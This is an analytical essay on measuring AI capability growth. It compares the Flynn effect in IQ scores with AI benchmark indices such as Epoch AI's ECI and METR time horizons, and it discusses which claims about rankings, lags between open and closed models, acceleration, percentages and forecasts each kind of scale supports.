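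Flynn attributed the gains to new habits of thought. A person in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have answered that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. The Similarities test gives full credit for answering that both are mammals. As schools and jobs taught more people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, more of them gave the second kind of answer. This would explain why scores on Similarities and Raven's matrices rose so much while vocabulary and arithmetic scores barely moved. On this account, people learned something real and useful, but narrower than general intelligence.

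Schooling cannot be the whole cause. Pietschnig and Voracek cite gains among children too young for school, and large gains that remain after researchers adjust for education. The gains also don't seem to require modern technology. *IQ on the Rise* compares children tested in 1984 and 1998 in Embu, a rural area of Kenya, and finds a clear rise in scores, largest on Raven's matrices.

Better nutrition, fewer infections and less lead in the blood could explain gains in very young children. The timing partly fits, since full-scale scores rose by about 0.72 points a year between the world wars but by only 0.21 during the Second World War, when food was scarce and stress severe in many countries. Pietschnig and Voracek suggest this connection but did not test it. Children also gained six times as much on Similarities as on vocabulary, which is harder to explain by better health unless health affects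 some abilities far more than others.

Greater familiarity with tests may explain part of the rise in scores, but substantial gains remained in studies that adjusted for changes in how people take tests. Schools, armies and employers adopted tests widely during the twentieth century, and people may have learned to work faster or to guess when unsure.

Pietschnig and Voracek attribute the general course of the rise mainly to slower life histories, meaning that people mature and have children later. To explain the differences between fluid and crystallised tests, they favour economic prosperity and social multipliers, in which people become better at reasoning because those around them have. They reached these conclusions by comparing each theory's predictions with the pattern of gains. Because several theories predict much of the same pattern, this comparison can rule out some causes more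 firmly than it can confirm others. For example, marriage between less closely related people could account for only about 3 points in 50 years, while full-scale scores rose by about 14.

### Stagnation and decline

The rise did not continue everywhere. In *The negative Flynn Effect*, Dutton, van der Linden and Lynn (2016) searched the literature using strict standards for samples and methods and found nine studies reporting falling scores in seven countries.

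Norway tests nearly all young men for military service, so its decline in scores is unusually well documented. In 2018, the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg used these records to compare brothers born in different years. Scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later, and the same pattern appeared between brothers. Changes in which families have children, or in how many immigrants are tested, cannot produce a difference between brothers, so the causes must be environmental, though the comparison does not identify them.

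In 2023, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues reported on almost 400,000 American adults who had taken a free online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning, matrices, and series of letters and numbers, but rose for mentally rotating three-dimensional objects. The participants were volunteers, so a change in who took the test could explain some of the trends.

*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports falling scores on abstract figure puzzles among secondary school students. The analysis met the condition of invariance, so a change in how the test worked is unlikely to explain the fall. The researchers also found tentative signs that the correlations between abilities were weakening, which they suggest may be why studies now disagree about whether IQ scores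 are rising or falling.

Weaker correlations would make any composite more sensitive to its choice of subtests, and Krakauer reports a similar and equally tentative decline in correlations among AI benchmarks. But scores can diverge even when correlations don't weaken. In the reasoning and vocabulary example, the two tests diverged by a full standard deviation while their correlation stayed at 0.7.

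### How far the comparison with AI holds

Over a century, schools taught people to think more like test designers. The closest counterpart in AI is training on problems that resemble benchmark questions. Developers train models heavily on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and many benchmarks consist of such problems. Both people and models may genuinely learn, but their scores rise most on tests similar to their training.

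Rates of improvement may differ more between AI abilities than they did between human ones. Fluid scores rose about twice as fast as crystallised scores over the century. METR estimated in 2025 that the time horizon doubled nearly seven times as often in competition mathematics as for Tesla's driving software. The comparison is rough because IQ points and doublings are different units, but it gives no reason to expect AI abilities to rise more evenly than human ones did.

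In another respect, the precedent is too pessimistic. The brains people are born with changed little between 1909 and 2013, which is one reason a rise of two standard deviations in general ability seemed implausible. Developers, however, change a model's size, training data and training method between releases. A very large gain in real ability is therefore much more plausible for AI, and test familiarity is less likely to explain most of a rise in scores.

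The same redesign makes invariance harder to assume. Wicherts and colleagues found that subtests worked differently for two generations of people, even though their minds were broadly similar. A reasoning model that writes out hundreds of intermediate steps may solve the same question quite differently from an older model that answers at once.

AI gains also extend to tasks with practical results, whereas the evidence for such gains in people was mostly indirect. The small speed-ups that newer models achieved in METR's NanoGPT trial are useful whether or not the models had practised similar tasks. But METR's mixed estimates of AI's effect on programmers' productivity suggest that benchmark gains do not carry over to all work at the same rate. Practical successes are evidence that some abilities rose, but they do not show whether 14 points a year is the right measure of the rise.

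Researchers could test whether AI gains are larger on benchmarks that load more heavily on the general factor, as te Nijenhuis and van der Flier did for people's gains on IQ tests. They would estimate each benchmark's loading from models released within a few months of each other, then compare the loadings with later models' gains on each benchmark. The ECI's discrimination parameters cannot replace these loadings, because they also reflect how fast scores on each benchmark rise.

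The main obstacle is that only a handful of AI models set a record in any year, whereas psychologists can test thousands of people from each generation. Including models behind the frontier would enlarge the sample, but factor loadings estimated from them may not hold for the models that determine the growth rate.

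## Which growth comparisons a single scale supports

Some claims about AI progress need a capability scale that only puts models in the correct order, while others also need equal units or a true zero. The table lists six common claims and the weakest type of scale on which each makes sense.

| Claim | Scale | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is more capable than model B | Ordinal | Agreed weights, or a model at least as good at everything |
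| Progress was faster this year than last | Interval | The same tests and weights in both years |
| Capability grew by 10% | Ratio | A zero that means no capability |
| One laboratory trails another by four months | Ordinal | One agreed order, and tests that work the same way for both laboratories |
| One group of models crossed a given interval faster than another | Ordinal | One agreed order, and two levels that both groups passed |
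| The index will reach a certain level by a certain date | Ordinal | A trend that continues, and a level that keeps its meaning |

### Agreeing on an order

The same models can rank in a different order when their scores are weighted differently. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested models on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table shows three models' average scores in each domain, calculated from CAISI's results.

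| Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | 79.5% | 69.5% | 59% |
| Natural sciences | 87.5% | 81.5% | 82% |
| Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.5 did at least as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro on all nine benchmarks, so no choice of weights can put the DeepSeek model ahead. The ranking of Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro depends on the weights. Opus 4.6 leads 71% to 63% if all five domains count equally, but DeepSeek V4 Pro leads 89% to 88% if only science and mathematics count.

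### The time between two levels

Once researchers agree on how to order models by capability, the dates on which models reach a given level do not depend on the units. Let *F*(*t*) be the frontier score on date *t*, and let *T*(*L*) be the first date on which *F*(*t*) is at least *L*. If a function *g* relabels every score and preserves the order, then *g*(*F*(*t*)) is at least *g*(*L*) on exactly the dates when *F*(*t*) is at least *L*. *T*(*L*) therefore stays the same, and so does the time between any two such dates.

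Suppose one laboratory scores 130 in January 2025 and 142 in January 2026, while a rival scores 130 in May 2025 and then makes no progress. If researchers relabel 130 as 50 and 142 as 78, the gap between the laboratories in January 2026 changes from 12 points to 28. On either scale, the rival reached the lower score four months after the first laboratory.

### How far open models trail closed ones

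Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, while developers offer closed models only through their own services. Epoch AI estimates that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11).

For each day in this period, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest ECI and found the latest date when the frontier was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. It treated an open model as caught up with an earlier record holder if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

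This rule favors open models. If Epoch AI had required the open model's own estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months. The rule also makes the lag depend on the amount of data. With fewer benchmark scores, the estimates would be noisier and an open model would beat more recent rivals in 5% of the samples, so the lag would shrink even though the models had not changed.

The lag depends only on the order of the models in each sample, so rescaling the ECI without changing that order would not affect it. But the order depends partly on the ECI formula, because the models were not all tested on the same benchmarks. A different link function could swap two closely matched models and change the lag slightly.

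Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers optimise more for public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, and the index covers only models with enough public results.

The length of a lag also depends on how it is defined. Suppose the closed frontier reached 150 in August and 153 in November, and an open model scores 151 the following April. The lag is eight months if measured from August, when the model it has just overtaken was released, but five months if measured from November, when the frontier passed 151. Epoch AI's method uses the second definition.

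### One model with several lags

A lag also depends on the tests used to rank the models. Three analyses compare GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models: CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), which uses Artificial Analysis's general index.

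| Tests | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

All five lags can be correct, because each uses a different order. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has only a few. A model may also get stuck in one because it lacks a cybersecurity skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan, and the results do not show which.

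The choice of tests can matter even more when a developer makes it. On benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier, but CAISI found a lag of about eight months on its own set of tests. CAISI's estimate is better evidence of the overall lag because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included private ones. The private tests account for much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro was one percentage point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, but 16 points behind on CAISI's private programming benchmark.

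AISI values the lag in cybersecurity because it gives defenders time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. But the measured lag is the time since closed models reached the level of today's open ones. Defenders need to know how long open models will take to catch up with today's closed models, which may be more or less than the measured lag. AISI notes that its result does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on its cybersecurity index. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap widened.

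### Which group moved faster

A change in the lag shows which group crossed an interval faster. If open models reach a lower level six months after closed ones and a higher level four months after, open models crossed the interval between those levels two months faster. This comparison holds whatever the size of the interval, because both groups crossed the same one.

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, open models' lag behind closed ones fell from 6 to 10 months for those released in early and mid-2025 to 4 to 7 months for the recent ones. Open models therefore seem to have improved faster over this range of cybersecurity ability than closed models had. On the general ECI, the lag grew slightly, from an average of three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate to four in 2026. This one-month increase is weak evidence that open models have slowed, because changing the rule for what counts as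 catching up alters the lag by two months.

The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models is less secure. Epoch AI's figures are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. Non-reasoning models reached 137.6 and the record-setting reasoning models started at 136.6, so the two groups overlap by only about one point. The claim that reasoning models improved more than twice as fast therefore holds only if a point represents the same gain in capability in both parts of the scale.

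### When every ability speeds up

Comparing this year's progress with last year's also requires equal units, because the frontier crosses a different interval each year. Large differences may still be clear on a less exact scale. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis notes that people can roughly rank some intervals without measuring them. For example, the difference in how democratic the United States and North Korea are is much larger than the difference between the United States and Iceland.

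Even with equal units, a comparison of two years can depend on the weights. It does not if the slowest domain in one period improves faster than the fastest domain in the other. If *gᵢ* is the growth of domain *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight, the index grows by

*G* = Σᵢ *wᵢgᵢ*

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so *G* lies between the growth of the slowest domain and that of the fastest. Suppose three domains gain 4, 6 and 8 points in the first year, and 9, 12 and 20 in the second. The index gains at most 8 points in the first year and at least 9 in the second, whatever weights its editors use each year.

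If the weights stay fixed, the weaker condition that every domain speeds up is enough. Suppose the three domains instead gain 7, 9 and 12 points in the second year, each more than in the first. Every index with fixed weights then speeds up too. But an index that moved all its weight from the third domain to the first would gain 8 points in the first year and 7 in the second, so it would slow down.

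Only the stronger condition requires common units across domains, because the weaker one compares each domain only with itself. Halving the size of a domain's unit would double its measured gains in both years, which would affect the comparison just as doubling the domain's weight would. The units within each domain's scale must still be equal.

The stronger condition will rarely hold for AI. By METR's 2025 estimates, the horizon in competition mathematics grew 16-fold in a year, so a later year would meet the condition only if its slowest domain grew even faster. Measurement error makes the condition even harder to meet, because the more domains researchers include, the more likely one is to look slow by chance.

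The weaker condition comes closer to holding for the apparent acceleration in 2024. Growth sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures, but not on the WeirdML index. If growth on WeirdML stayed exactly constant, any fixed mixture that gave some weight to another measure would still have accelerated, but if it slowed even slightly, a mixture with enough weight on WeirdML would show a slowdown. Agreement between measures also does not support the comparison if their tests changed in similar ways, as Lewis argues they did. Some of the early data are weak too, and Epoch AI advises caution with ECI values from before 2023.

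### Percentages and forecasts

A percentage needs a quantity with a true zero, such as the odds of success on a task. CAISI uses a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, so the odds for GPT-5.5 are about 14 times as high. This ratio does not depend on where CAISI puts the zero of its scale, but it holds only if the same factor applies to every task. It also describes only success on CAISI's questions, so GPT-5.5 is not necessarily 14 times as capable.

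A forecast that the index will reach a certain level by a certain date means the same thing on any relabelled scale, but the same forecasting method may give different dates on different scales. Suppose the frontier scores 135, 149 and 163 in successive years. Extending the straight line gives 177 a year later. If researchers relabel the scale so that every 14 points doubles the value, the three scores become 1, 2 and 4, and 177 becomes 8. The latest yearly gain is now 2, so a forecaster who expected that gain to continue would predict that the frontier needs two years to reach the same level, not one.

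The past scores support the first forecast better, because they lie on a straight line only on the first scale. A scale can therefore be useful for forecasting even if its units do not represent equal amounts of capability, as long as the trend on it is simple and continues.

A trend that fits past data well may not continue. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that METR's exponential trend explained 98% of the variance in the logarithms of the time horizons, but that METR's original study offered no quantitative evidence against alternatives. An S-shaped logistic curve, for instance, looks almost exponential at first. It is 10% below its initial exponential curve when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches half.

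The target level also has to keep the same meaning over time, but Epoch AI may revise the two models that fix the scale, and new data can shift old scores. A forecaster can avoid some of this ambiguity by translating the level into a benchmark score. For example, an ECI of 177 corresponds to an expected score of about 93% on WeirdML, using the difficulty and discrimination given earlier.

### Outside anchors

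Researchers can also try to give an index's points a meaning by tying them to something outside the index. Fithian compares METR's time horizon with the Lexile framework for reading, which likewise ties a score without natural units to a quantity people can interpret. The ECI has no such tie, so it can combine many more benchmarks, but its values are harder to interpret.

**Results on other benchmarks.** An index is more useful if it predicts scores on benchmarks that were not used to calculate it, as in Zhu's test with left-out benchmarks. Accurate predictions show that the index contains information about other tasks, but not that its points are equal units, since a relabelled index can predict equally well. Predictions can also fail for some kinds of model. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on public science and mathematics tests would have poorly predicted its results on CAISI's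 private programming test.

Time horizons translate index points into task lengths. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes a fit in which the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with Anthropic's version of the index. The fit could extend estimates to models that METR cannot measure well because its suite has very few tasks longer than 16 hours, but those estimates rely on the line continuing beyond the data. METR should still be able to measure these models' 80% horizons, which are shorter, so its later results can test the predictions.

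An earlier set of predictions shows how large the errors can be for a single model. The news site Aigazine reports that Epoch AI used ECI scores to predict a horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a fit that explained 92% of the variance across models. METR's estimate was 4.9 hours. Part of the difference may be error in METR's measurement, but it amounts to nearly one doubling, or about four months of progress. A good fit across many years of models can therefore still be too imprecise to compare two recent releases.

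The link also depends on careful calibration. Anthropic initially set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 on its index and later corrected the mistake. An equation fitted to Epoch AI's scale would have given wrong horizons for the miscalibrated scores.

**Compute for a fixed performance.** Researchers can ask how much training computation a newer model needs to match an older one. Like a crossing time, this comparison uses a fixed level of capability, so the scale's units don't have to be equal. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations and training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and has a higher ECI, so the computation needed to reach GPT-4's level had fallen to a sixth or less in that time.

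This measures efficiency rather than ability. In Lewis's example, a model matches another with a tenth of the computation. If its developer used the full amount, the resulting model would be better, but not necessarily ten times as capable. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions, which has become important for reasoning models. Epoch AI has no compute estimates for many recent closed models, so this anchor is least reliable for frontier models.

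Revenue has equal units and a true zero. The price customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, even if nobody can say how much more capable the new model is. Lewis adds that it is hard to know whether anyone should care about an ECI of 300, while a doubling of unemployment would obviously matter.

Revenue can rise because of subsidies, marketing or wider adoption while models stay the same. It can also exaggerate small differences in capability. If two models cost the same and one is slightly better at everything, most customers may choose the better one, giving it many times the revenue of the other. According to Lewis, AI companies' revenue is growing roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to detect. The growth rate on an economic scale therefore depends heavily on which measure the scale uses.

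### One number, a profile or a range

A profile reports each domain separately, so it does not need weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, gives one comparison for cybersecurity and another for overall capability, which is more useful to a network defender than a single average. Profiles work best when they report each domain as a lag in months, because lags do not require a scale with equal units. But each value rests on fewer tests. Epoch AI, for example, calculates a domain score from as few as two benchmarks.

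The profile for a specific question can include evidence from outside the benchmarks. To judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, Lewis suggests also looking at recorded incidents, newly reported vulnerabilities and the price of insurance. None of these measures capability cleanly, but people can observe and forecast all of them.

Reporting a range keeps the summary but shows how much it depends on the weights. Suppose people agree that each of CAISI's five domains deserves between 10% and 40% of the total. The average lead of Claude Opus 4.6 over DeepSeek V4 Pro then lies between 3 and 12 percentage points, so Opus 4.6 is ahead under all acceptable weights. Growth can be far more sensitive to the weights. In the earlier example with mathematics and driving, it ranged from 1.9-fold to 12.6-fold a year. Such a wide range shows that the weights matter more than the data. These ranges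 reflect only disagreement about weights, not errors in the tests or unequal units.

A single number is still useful when a decision needs a summary. For example, a buyer has to find models of similar capability to compare prices fairly. CAISI compared the costs of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, whose overall scores are close, at 800 and 749. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Choosing models for this kind of comparison requires ranking them and roughly matching their capability, but it doesn't require a growth rate.

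A single index can also limit selective reporting. With a profile of separate scores, a developer can advertise the domain where its model looks best, as DeepSeek could by choosing its own benchmarks. An evaluator who fixes the tests and weights before seeing the results cannot choose them to suit those results. Others may reasonably prefer different weights and can calculate their own index if the evaluator also publishes the separate scores.
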